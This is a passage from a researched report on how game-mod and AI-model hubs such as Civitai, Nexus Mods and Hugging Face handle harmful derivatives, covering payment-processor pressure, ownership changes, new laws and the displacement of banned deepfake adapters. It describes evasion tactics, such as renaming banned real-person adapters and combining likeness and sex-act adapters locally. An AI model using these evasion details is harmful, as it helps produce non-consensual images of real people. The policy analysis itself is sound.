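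The volunteers were right about the road speeds, but part of the wider alarm was wrong. The Reddit moderator had told journalists that a hidden updater inside Chaos's Harmony could install anything on players' computers, and the press reported around 35,000 downloads. Colossal Order found no keyloggers or viruses in the Workshop's mods. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cities: Skylines mods banned for blocking users* explains that the updater was a separate, clearly labelled mod. Colossal Order identified only about 50 affected users, according to NME's *‘Cities: Skylines’ developer releases statement on malware risk*. Removing the updater was still reasonable, because it could have delivered malware later. But because such rumours can be wrong, a platform should check an accusation before acting on it, even when the accusers are experienced and partly right.

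### Short-lived communities around models

The Traffic Manager team had a mod to maintain and players who reported problems. Few models have anything similar. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the comments and proposed changes on Hugging Face's public models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of the 1,122,334 models, or 8.5 percent, had any. Those that did had two participants on average, and activity lasted about six weeks. Larger groups were no more durable, and participation tended to fall more steeply the more people had taken part.

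Users had little reason to stay with a model because developers kept releasing better ones. They also had little to work on, since most outsiders could contribute only to a model's documentation, whereas a volunteer can fix a bug in a mod's code. Choksi and colleagues followed users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, and found that they moved together from one new release to the next. Many of their comments were about getting a model to run. On the page for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, one Hugging Face employee had written 29 percent of the comments.

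Users also helped each other get around restrictions. Meta required people to request access to Llama 3, and those it turned away complained on the model's page. Other users, who were the people best placed to report unauthorised copies, told them where to find re-uploaded ones.

The study covers only Hugging Face, and many model makers prefer to talk on Discord or Reddit. Longer-lasting groups may exist there, but their members can't remove anything from a hub.

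### What model makers want from hubs

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models by modifying existing ones. Seventeen did it as a hobby alongside another job, and two took commissions. Seventeen of the 19 relied heavily on a community of other makers, mostly through Discord servers. The interviews lasted 75 to 90 minutes and included a discussion of safety guidelines based on Civitai's.

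All 19 recognised the danger of models that produce sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people. Twelve thought hubs must act decisively against models capable of serious harm, while seven had reservations about strict rules. One of the seven made memes of football players and felt a ban on models of real people would unfairly rule out harmless jokes. Others didn't see how they could promise a model was safe when they had built it on somebody else's and couldn't control how people used it.

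Most of the makers' other requests were for their own benefit. They wanted hubs to reward original work and help them establish legal ownership of their models. Nine worried that other makers would copy their ideas and take their audience. Yet many trained their models on pictures collected from the web without checking the licences, and considered the results original because they combined so many sources. One participant doubted that anyone on Civitai could claim full ownership, since every model there came from other models.

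Participants generally accepted responsibility for how they made a model, but held users responsible for what they did with it. One had found pornographic images made with his model against his wishes, and had no way to stop the people making them. Several wanted tools to trace and block such uses. Another participant said "ethics are boring" and explained that makers produce offensive models because audiences want them.

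The rules of the makers' communities mostly protected members from each other. A group might expel someone for copying another member's model, and one participant said that nobody serious about the work would risk being flagged. But the groups did not strictly enforce rules against models that could cause explicit harm unless the harm directly affected members. This is the most direct evidence that makers protect each other before outsiders, though Kang and colleagues attribute it to a single participant. People who volunteer to discuss responsible development with academics may also be more careful than most makers.

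### Paid mods for *Skyrim*

Most modders and fine-tuners work for enjoyment and recognition. On 24 April 2015, Valve and Bethesda began a trial that also let modders earn money by selling *Skyrim* mods on the Steam Workshop, starting with 19 mods. Buyers chose a price within a set range, and Bethesda took 45 percent, Valve 30 and the modder 25, according to UESP's *Skyrim Mod:Paid Mods*. Valve wanted to let modders work on mods full time and hoped that more mods would grow into products like *Counter-Strike*, as it explained in PC Gamer's *Valve has removed paid mods functionality from Steam Workshop*.

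A dispute over borrowed work broke out almost at once. *Art of the Catch*, a fishing mod, needed a separate free download that contained a file from FNIS, an animation tool by a modder called Fore. GameSpot's *Skyrim Paid Mod Removed Amid Controversy* reports that Fore complained that nobody had asked for permission. Fore also objected to selling mods at all. The fishing mod's makers replied that a confidentiality agreement had stopped them from contacting other modders, and that Valve had told them they could rely on a separate free download.

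They took the mod off sale, and one of them, Chesko, asked Valve to delete it and another of Chesko's paid mods. Valve refused because people had already bought them, and kept the files available to those buyers. Chesko was furious at losing control of the mods, the second of which belonged entirely to its makers (CIO's *Days later, Steam community is still in an uproar over paid mods*).

Other modders began withdrawing free mods from Nexus Mods because they feared someone would steal and sell them. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against the scheme, according to GW Law, and many objected to the modders' small share. A protest mod reached the top of the *Skyrim* list on Steam. On 27 April Valve ended the sales and promised full refunds, admitting that "we didn't understand exactly what we were doing" (Engadget's *Valve removes option to sell paid 'Skyrim' mods* (2015)).

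Joseph (2018), in *The Discourse of Digital Dispossession*, calls this a revolt against turning leisure and play into a commodity. The complaints about theft suggest that modders may also have had a more practical motive. They had borrowed from each other's work on the understanding that nobody would profit from it, so once mods had prices, any borrowed file could cause a dispute. The scheme lasted only four days, too short a time to show what modders would have made for money, but some stopped sharing mods they had already made. Paid mods can work under other conditions, and Bethesda brought them back to *Skyrim* in December 2023.

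### Civitai's bounties

The *Skyrim* trial let modders sell mods they had already made, whereas Civitai let users offer money for models and pictures that didn't exist yet. To post a bounty, a user describes what they want, uploads example pictures and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, which costs a dollar per thousand. Other users compete to fulfil the request.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62 percent asked for an adapter and 30 percent for pictures. An adapter can produce any number of pictures and pass from user to user, whereas someone who pays for a picture gets only one. Overall, 84 percent of the requests had led to an award.

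Adult content made up 48 percent of requests over the whole period, and its weekly share had passed half by September 2024. The category is broad, since a request counted as adult if even one example picture showed partial nudity or graphic violence, or if its text asked for adult material. Seventeen percent had at least one picture that Civitai had put in its most extreme category.

The researchers found 323 requests for depictions of real people, about 7 percent of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 men. Actors were by far the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 were openly adult requests, but an adapter made for innocent pictures of an actress can also help someone make pornographic ones. The figure of 24 may also be too low, because the language model the researchers used for sorting did not process very explicit pictures. For those requests, they searched only the titles and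 descriptions for real people.

Bounties for adult content paid $6.00 on average and others paid $5.30, a small difference given how widely the rewards varied. The bounty system therefore seems to have rewarded whatever users requested, without favouring adult content much. Bounties totalled only about $27,000, though some requesters arranged further payments in the comments.

Bounties account for very little of what Civitai hosted. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined records of 231,252 models and more than 40 million images. It found 33,804 adapters labelled as copies of real people, about 15 percent of all adapters. That is roughly a hundred times the number of bounties for real people, so makers must have produced nearly all of these adapters without one. Civitai offered other rewards. Users could tip makers in Buzz and vote to feature a model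 in the site's image generators, and a "celebrity-creator leaderboard" ranked the people who made models of celebrities.

The adult share of images posted to the site rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic argue that rewards for attention helped cause the increase, but they had no similar site without such rewards to compare with. The share may also have risen because people who wanted ordinary pictures moved to commercial image generators. Wagner and Cetinic's adult category seems to include pictures of people in revealing clothes, which Ghosh and colleagues counted as safe, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

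Some of the sexual content came from the software used to caption training images. Anyone training an adapter needs a caption for each picture, and most people let software write them. The most popular captioning programs get their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime site with many sexual tags. Among the heavily downloaded models whose captions the researchers could read, about half had at least one sexual tag in those captions. If a hub changed its rewards but kept recommending the same training tools, this source of sexual content would remain.

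### Who bears the harm

In most of these disputes, the people who acted had something to lose. The Traffic Manager team was handling complaints about bugs that Chaos had caused, and Fore had seen part of a free tool end up in a paid product. But when someone posts a bounty for an actress's likeness, the requester wants the adapter, the maker wants the Buzz, and the actress probably knows nothing about it. When Civitai later banned models of real people, some users worked to save the models.

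This suggests that communities police harms to their own members better than harms to outsiders. Most groups around models are short-lived, which could also explain the lack of action, but it can't be the whole reason, because model users did organise to check the claims made for Reflection-70B and to show that Llama3-V was largely a copy. They had the skill to investigate and used it when someone had misled them or taken credit for another maker's work.

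Some members do consider outsiders. Civitai users publicly questioned the ethics of one request for pictures of a real woman. The requester replied that she was his wife, and nobody on the site could check that or ask her. In the interviews, one maker described asking other members whether a model's pictures of Muslim women's hairstyles were religiously appropriate. Another tested other people's models before using them, partly so that her audience would not come across harmful images unexpectedly. None of these people had the authority to remove a model.

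Nexus Mods' removal of the *Starfield* pronoun mod is a weaker counterexample, because the company made that decision. Some players were angry, and one wrote "R.I.P Nexus" on the game's Steam forum, according to 404 Media.

Communities also miss harms to their own members. A security company, not a user, identified the malware in the fake OpenAI repository, after the repository had topped Hugging Face's trending list. Malicious wallpapers had been on Steam for ten months when Kaspersky reported them. The volunteers who tracked stolen *Minecraft* mods eventually stopped updating their list. Members may not notice that they have been harmed, since malware such as a password stealer is designed to stay hidden. Players of *Cities: Skylines*, by contrast, could see their traffic slow down and knew whom to tell.

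Users can gain reputation from work that harms outsiders. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study of Civitai that found makers of abusive content often became more prominent. Wanting other users' respect deters someone from stealing a member's model, but it may encourage the same person to make a convincing likeness of a celebrity.

A hub can reasonably let users do much of the searching for copied models and broken or malicious files, as long as staff check their reports. For models that harm outsiders, the hub's own staff need to search too, and people without an account need a way to complain. Civitai had part of such a system. Many of its bounties for real people carried a notice that allowed only work-safe images and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. But the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 adult requests, and only someone who had already found the page could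 use it. Civitai banned bounties for real people altogether in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests were still on the site when they wrote their paper.

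## Pressure from owners, payment companies and the law

Civitai's users did little to keep models of real people off the site, and for years the company only limited what people could do with them. It banned the models in May 2025, largely because card payment companies insisted. Outsiders can change a platform's rules without persuading its users. A payment company can cut off a site's income, a government can fine its operator, and a new owner can replace the people who write the rules.

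### Civitai loses its card payments

Most websites take cards through a payment processor, which works with a bank. That bank has to follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. A processor that decides a website is too risky can drop it without showing that the site has broken any law.

Civitai earned money by selling memberships and Buzz. Civitai (2025) later told its users that in January 2025 payment processors had demanded that it remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. In April the company tried narrower restrictions instead, banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

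These concessions failed to satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would end that Friday. The processor then withdrew a day early. Civitai blamed a policy against AI sites that allow user-made adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". When some users asked why it didn't now reverse the April rules, Civitai replied that other processors, which specialise in risky businesses, would not even talk to it without those rules.

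On 22 May the site banned all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the ban as a requirement for continuing those talks, to be met within the week, a deadline set by the payment companies. The update also mentioned new laws that gave Civitai reason to expect more trouble, including the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier.

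The ban did more against fake pornography than Civitai's earlier rules. Maiberg (2025) explains in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the site had always forbidden sexual images of real people without their consent, but had hosted adapters that copied a person's appearance and others that depicted particular sex acts. People downloaded one of each and combined them on their own computers, where Civitai's rules had no effect. Once the ban removed the appearance adapters, people had to find copies elsewhere or train their own.

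Members of a Telegram channel for such images complained that the models had already disappeared, and one prolific maker wrote that the removals "really affect me". A member of a group trying to save the models reported that many thousands could not be backed up. These comments show that the ban inconvenienced users, but not how many fewer images people made. Maiberg expected the disruption to be short, because the original makers could upload their models elsewhere. Maiberg also doubted that Civitai could detect new models of people who weren't famous.

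The ban also removed a lot of lawful material. It covered innocent portraits of public figures, and even fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. It made no exception for people who had agreed to appear in a model. Civitai hoped to develop a way to verify consent so that some of these models could return. Until then, a total ban spared moderators from having to investigate who had consented.

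Civitai's main site still didn't regain card payments. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the company turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the site, into a separate platform that had no adult content and could take cards. The main site kept its adult content and relied on other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. According to Sogni's marketing page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), Civitai moved its full catalogue in April 2026 to another site that accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor, so its account may not be neutral.

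Tensor.Art, another site where people share and run image models, came under the same pressure. It "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Payment companies can move quickly, and they got Civitai to do something that two years of critical press coverage had not. But they were protecting themselves from risky business, and adult content of any kind worried them more than the lack of consent did. They also have little influence over free downloads, because someone who uploads a stripped language model to Hugging Face without charging for it has no card payments to lose.

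### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

Game stores faced similar demands in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Valve added a rule to Steam against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, their banks or the card networks, and removed some adult games.

The smaller store itch.io went further and hid many adult games from its search and listings while it reviewed them. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is actively reaching out to other payment processors* reports that the hidden games included some that weren't pornographic but had adult, subversive or suggestive themes. A small company that might lose its income within days can't review thousands of games first, so it hides everything with the same tag.

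Developers struggled to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard (2025) denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions. It said that it allowed all lawful purchases but expected shops to prevent unlawful ones, including sales of illegal adult content. Valve replied that Mastercard had never spoken to it directly, but that payment processors had, citing a Mastercard rule about sales that could damage Mastercard's brand. Both accounts can be true, since Mastercard writes a broad rule and each company that applies it interprets it cautiously.

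A modder banned by Nexus Mods at least gets a written policy and one appeal. A developer whose game was removed from Steam under the new rule couldn't look up the standards the game had broken or appeal to the company that had applied them. Civitai's ban on content depicting real people was broader than necessary, but users could tell what it covered.

### New owners at Nexus Mods and Hugging Face

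Robin Scott handed Nexus Mods to new owners in June 2025, after running it for almost 24 years. In comments below the announcement, which Scott posted as Dark0ne, three of the new owners, who signed as Marinus, Nikolai and Victor, addressed users' main worries. They said that mods would remain free, the site would not claim to own them, and lifetime members would keep their memberships. They also promised not to introduce paid mods, which was sensible given what had happened with *Skyrim* in 2015.

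Users also asked about Chosen, a business they had connected with the sale. The owners replied only that the post had been about Scott and that they themselves made the final decisions. They made no promises about which mods the site would host. A change in the law led to stricter rules on adult content a few weeks later, though some users suspected the new owners were responsible.

The sale of Hugging Face is much larger. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion is for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for keeping employees (secwatch.observer, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027*, 2026). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026). Nvidia is evidently paying more for the site's position than for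 its current income.

In the announcement *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. He also promised that users would be free to choose their software, cloud provider and hardware, and wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to build or run anything through the site. These promises matter commercially because Hugging Face also works with hardware that competes with Nvidia's.

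The announcement says almost nothing about moderation. It mentions "safety" once, in a list of things Nvidia's engineers could help improve. It doesn't say whether the content policy will change, how many moderators the site will have or what will happen to the thousands of stripped models. It also doesn't say how long the promises will hold, and no outsider is responsible for checking that they are kept.

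Nvidia has conflicting interests. It sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it benefits from a large catalogue. It is also, by its own count, the biggest contributor of open models and data to the site, and would be enforcing rules against its own uploads and its rivals'. But a company of its size can easily pay for the testing and staff that Hugging Face has lacked, and has far more to lose from a scandal or a quarrel with a government.

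The sale has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia and Hugging Face still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that recent turmoil at Nvidia hadn't derailed the plan. Huang had left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December.

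The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its competitors, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. These questions are about competition, so regulators could force Nvidia to treat every chipmaker fairly and still leave it free to moderate the site as much or as little as it likes.

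### How the Online Safety Act changed Nexus Mods

The UK's Online Safety Act requires sites that host users' content to assess the risk of illegal material, remove any they find and protect children from some lawful material. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025.

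GamesRadar+'s *Weeks after changing owners, Nexus Mods updates rules* describes how Nexus Mods responded that summer. The site rewrote its terms to define illegal content more clearly and introduced automatic detection of child sexual abuse material. Staff would ban anyone who uploaded such material and report them to the National Crime Agency. The site also added ten tags for lawful adult content, including "Extreme Violence", "Self-harm" and "Eating disorders", which players can use to filter out mods. A mod's author can't remove one of these tags if a moderator added it.

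The site also planned age checks for most adult content, only for users in the UK and the EU. It refused to remove adult mods instead, calling them a core part of the site. Scott had "big misgivings" about how the authorities were enforcing the law, but wrote that he would have made the same changes to avoid being "fined out of existence".

Civitai chose to block British visitors from 24 July 2025, the day before the new duties began. In a notice preserved in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it said that a team of its size could not manage the age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff. The law therefore led one platform to improve its labels and another to block British users, and the block did not help a British woman whose likeness someone abroad had turned into an adapter.

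Ofcom can't demand much more from a foreign site than that it block British users. In July 2026, after a suicide forum outside the UK had blocked most of them, Ofcom (2026) concluded that the Online Safety Act could achieve no more, because further changes would have affected users in other countries, beyond its jurisdiction. In September Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on adult and messaging services. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that several of the 25 services Ofcom contacted began adopting StopNCII, which recognises intimate images by their hashes, and several others blocked British users. Hashes can stop people from sharing a known picture again, but not from making a new one with an adapter.

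### Whom the other laws bind

Most laws that affect model derivatives apply to only some of the people involved. The table shows the main ones as they stood in December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Hub | In force since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developer, and a modifier above the one-third line | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
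| EU ban on undressing systems | Supplier and user of the system | Agreed in May 2026, with a start date of 2 December 2026 |
| UK offence of creating intimate images without consent | User | In force since February 2026 |
| UK offence concerning undressing tools | Maker and supplier of the tool | Enacted in 2026 |
| UK offence concerning child-abuse image generators | Developer, modifier, hub and user | Enacted in 2026 |
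| US Take It Down Act | User who publishes an image, and the site that hosts it | Offences since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| US limits on open weights | Depends on the proposal | No general ban |

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on hosting, requires a hub to offer an easy way to report illegal content and to give uploaders reasons when it removes their files. Larger platforms must also let uploaders appeal. A hub isn't liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if someone sends a clear notice and it fails to act promptly. The Act bars governments from making a hub monitor everything it stores.

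This helps a person who finds an unlawful model of herself, because notifying the hub starts the time it has to act. It is less useful against a stripped language model, since publishing one is not in itself illegal under EU law. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have a broader duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Hugging Face has about 18 million developers worldwide, by Nvidia's count, which suggests that it falls below that threshold, though the law also counts visitors without accounts.

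### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. It exempts developers of freely available open-weight models from some of the paperwork, except for the most powerful models, whose developers must also assess and reduce serious risks.

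Someone who changes a model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this normally happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. The new provider is responsible only for the modification, so it has to document what it changed and what data it added. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but a court could interpret it differently.

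A common estimate multiplies the number of weights N by the number of training tokens D, and the result by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a base model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 800 novels, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, only the amount of text differs, and the fine-tuner would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

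If fine-tuners can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For most models it is one third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 7,000 times what the fine-tune in this example used.

Adapters and merges generally fall even further below the threshold, so the rule doesn't cover nearly any of the derivatives on Hugging Face. This spares hobbyists paperwork they couldn't manage, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. Even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about one six-hundredth of the text needed to reach the one-third threshold.

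The rule could cover a company that spends months heavily training another developer's base model. Such companies are few and easy to find, and their changes may well matter. The rule is nearly irrelevant to stripped models.

### Undressing tools and child-abuse image generators

European lawmakers have written separate rules for sexual images, with no minimum amount of computation. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Suppliers may not sell or release a system for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards against it, and nobody may use a system to make such images. The agreed start date was 2 December 2026.

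The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A system adds things such as a user interface to a model. A hosted image editor on Hugging Face looks like a system, while a downloadable adapter looks more like a component. The ban should therefore be easier to use against the image editors that failed AI Forensics' tests than against the files behind them. It may also be unclear who supplies a hosted editor, since one person writes the page and Hugging Face runs it.

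Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so, even if nobody shares the image. The UK government also used its Crime and Policing Bill to outlaw making or supplying tools designed to undress people in images. This second offence covers people who never make an image themselves, but prosecutors will have to show what a tool was for. A vague description of the tool will make that harder, as it does under Hugging Face's purpose rule.

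The same bill created the broadest offence. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that the offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, published this account in March, before the bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that spring. An offence in a new Act can need a separate order to bring it into force.

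Because the offence includes possession, it covers copies that people have already downloaded, which almost no other measure against harmful derivatives does. This matters because adapters are easy to make and share. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, 20 to 30 pictures and about 15 minutes of training can be enough to copy a particular child's appearance. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum, some of which imitated known victims of abuse. A hub can do nothing about files on that forum, but police who seize a member's computer could charge the member with possessing them.

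Generating one of these images is a crime, even if a developer or hub does it only to check whether a model can. The British government therefore moved to let approved organisations test models lawfully. The foundation hopes to be one of them, and wants models tested both before and after release. A hub could then send a suspicious adapter to an approved tester.

Laws in other countries have gaps. The Internet Watch Foundation found no US federal law that explicitly bans these generators, although making the images is illegal. When the foundation published its account, EU institutions were still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute a model designed to make such images.

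### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. The ban took effect when the president signed the Act in May 2025, and websites had another year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, a site that mainly hosts users' content has had to take down a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which settled the Hot Coffee case, enforces this duty.

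The Act covers images, so if an uploader advertises an adapter with a nude picture of an actress, the actress can have the picture removed, but the Act doesn't require the site to remove the adapter that made it. Civitai mentioned the Act when it banned content depicting real people, but the ban went well beyond what the Act requires.

For other kinds of harm, US law gives hubs a lot of protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post, though it doesn't block federal criminal charges. Courts have had little chance to decide how it applies to model weights.

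### American proposals to restrict open weights

A government could try to stop dangerous derivatives by restricting the base models. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May the Trump administration announced it would scrap the rule. Senator Josh Hawley also introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics feared the bill would make it a crime to download a model such as DeepSeek's, but Congress has not passed it.

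The idea returned in 2026. In August, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the United States as considering a ban on open-weight AI. Nvidia warned investors, in its filing on the Hugging Face purchase, that governments might restrict open models, which could harm the platform. Huang had also co-written an open letter defending open models. As of December, there was no general federal ban on publishing or downloading open weights.

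The effect of such a law would depend on whom it bound. A ban on releasing weights would stop American developers but not Z.ai or Alibaba. A ban on hosting would make Hugging Face remove Chinese models, but people could still get them from sites abroad. A ban on downloading would criminalize defensive work such as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack. Any of these bans would also remove many harmless derivatives along with their base models, much as itch.io hid harmless games along with those that had drawn complaints.

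### A senator's letter to Hugging Face

Politicians can also put pressure on a hub without passing a law. On 30 July 2026, two days after WIRED reported on AI Forensics' audit of image editors, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue. In the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked what checks a hosted tool had to pass before it went public, how many tools Hugging Face had found that could make intimate images without consent, and how many it had removed. She also asked how a person in such an image can notify the company.

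Hassan set a deadline of 20 August. A letter like this doesn't oblige a company to answer or to publish its answer. The letter also records Hugging Face's reported comments to WIRED. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

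That claim is more convincing for the platform as a whole than for the tools in question. Hugging Face hosts about a million small applications, each with its own code, and no single filter would fit all of them. But it could require developers of popular image editors to include a filter, and it could test whether the filter works. Hassan asked whether the company had tried either kind of filter and what had prevented it. A detailed answer would show how much of the gap came from technical limits and how much from a decision to leave safeguards to each developer.

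## Where removed files go

A hub that removes a file deletes only its own copy. Anyone who already downloaded the file can upload it elsewhere, and people who want it can look for it there. This movement of files and users, known as displacement, can undo much of a removal's effect, but rarely all of it, because some people give up when a file becomes harder to find.

### Sites for mods that others refuse

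Explicit mods have had their own sites for years. The best known is LoversLab, which Forum Directory describes as a forum where modders share adult mods, help each other with installation and work on projects together. Other sites host mods meant to offend. Nexus Mods once said in a notice that it had banned an uploader partly for endorsing an outside site designed to host inflammatory content.

Nexus Mods counted 49.5 million members in April 2024, but there seems to be no comparable count for the specialised sites, so their reach is harder to establish. After Nexus Mods removed the Trump mod for *Marvel Rivals*, one player asked on a Steam forum where else to go. In the post, *nexus mods alternative*, the player complained that ModDB no longer got many mods, LoversLab was mainly for explicit content and the Steam Workshop limited file sizes. This is only one player's opinion, but it shows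 how a removal can put off someone who isn't looking for anything in particular.

Adult-game modders faced a bigger disruption when GitHub banned or suspended dozens of accounts without explanation. According to 404 Media's *Content Moderation*, they wondered whether to move to alternatives such as GitGoon. The modders estimated that 80 to 90 projects by 40 to 50 people went offline. Users of at least one developer's mods ran into broken links. According to PC Gamer's *An MVP of ultrawide patches for triple-A games*, Lyall, who makes widescreen patches for ordinary games, also lost a whole GitHub library and appealed. Modders who have kept their files can upload them again, but they can't repair every link that other people have posted.

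### The models that Civitai banned

Civitai banned models of real people on 22 May 2025, largely because payment companies insisted on it. Some users had already started saving models, and 404 Media reports that they began organising on the chat service Discord earlier that month. The archiving sped up after Civitai's announcement gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before the models came down. By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, and some had shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

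That month 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. They had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists had built a separate website for finding them, where a visitor could enter a model's old name, its former Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash and get a page with sample pictures and links to copies on Hugging Face.

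Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media. That means about a tenth of them had turned up on Hugging Face within two months. The archivists were still uploading, and they may have saved the most popular models first, in which case that tenth would account for a much larger share of downloads.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and more than a week later the models were still up. Transformer then sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. Hugging Face removed some but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. It also did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the collection, one of whom mentioned the archive in their profile. One model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by then, so it went up well before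 Civitai's ban.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, traced copies across eight hubs. They searched for 99 terms based on the hubs' rules, sorted the results with a language model, and found 23,947 image models advertised for something that at least one hub restricts. This definition is broad. Three quarters of the models were for sexual content, and more than a third infringed intellectual property, for example by copying a cartoon character.

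Of these models, 8,318 were on an archive site that mostly links to files stored elsewhere. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on adult content, the archive added almost half of that month's new listings across all eight hubs. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so this looks more like someone making backup copies than like makers leaving, though Wang and colleagues call it a migration. When the researchers checked, 997 of the archive's models, or 12 percent, were no longer on Civitai but were still available.

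The backup copies depended on a small number of people. Wang and colleagues followed the archive's links to 3,820 files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to 424 accounts. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files. About 80 percent of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so ordinary visitors had little reason to report them. But a moderator could easily search for repositories with hundreds of image adapters and no description, and a small team could review 424 accounts by hand.

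Some hubs also copy models from each other to enlarge their catalogues, so a file may have spread before anyone objects to it. Makers don't always welcome this, and four added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' descriptions. The phrases help them search for unauthorised copies and may get those copies blocked on strictly moderated sites.

### Two studies of 4chan

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines 282,154 comments posted from 9 June to 21 November 2025 on 4chan, a forum where most people post anonymously. The comments came from 813 threads about making fake sexual images of real people. The researchers used keywords to find mentions of models, adapters, guides and other resources, and checked the method on 200 comments that people had labelled. About 12 percent of all comments mentioned at least one resource.

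Mentions rose briefly in July and August, two months after Civitai's ban. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people who had shared resources through Civitai may have moved to 4chan. In support of this, one user wrote in July that people had been making new celebrity adapters privately since the ban, and asked for two that the user couldn't find.

The timing isn't proof, because the researchers began collecting comments 18 days after the ban and have no earlier figures to compare with. Their June data also cover only 22 days, so July would have had 41 percent more mentions than June even if people had mentioned resources equally often every day.

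Other events could have contributed to the rise. MrDeepFakes, a large site for fake pornography, closed on 4 May. In July, Tensor.Art restricted models of celebrities, according to 404 Media. News about the Hugging Face copies may also have sent more people looking for them. A stronger study would have started in early spring and also followed a similar forum whose users had never relied on Civitai.

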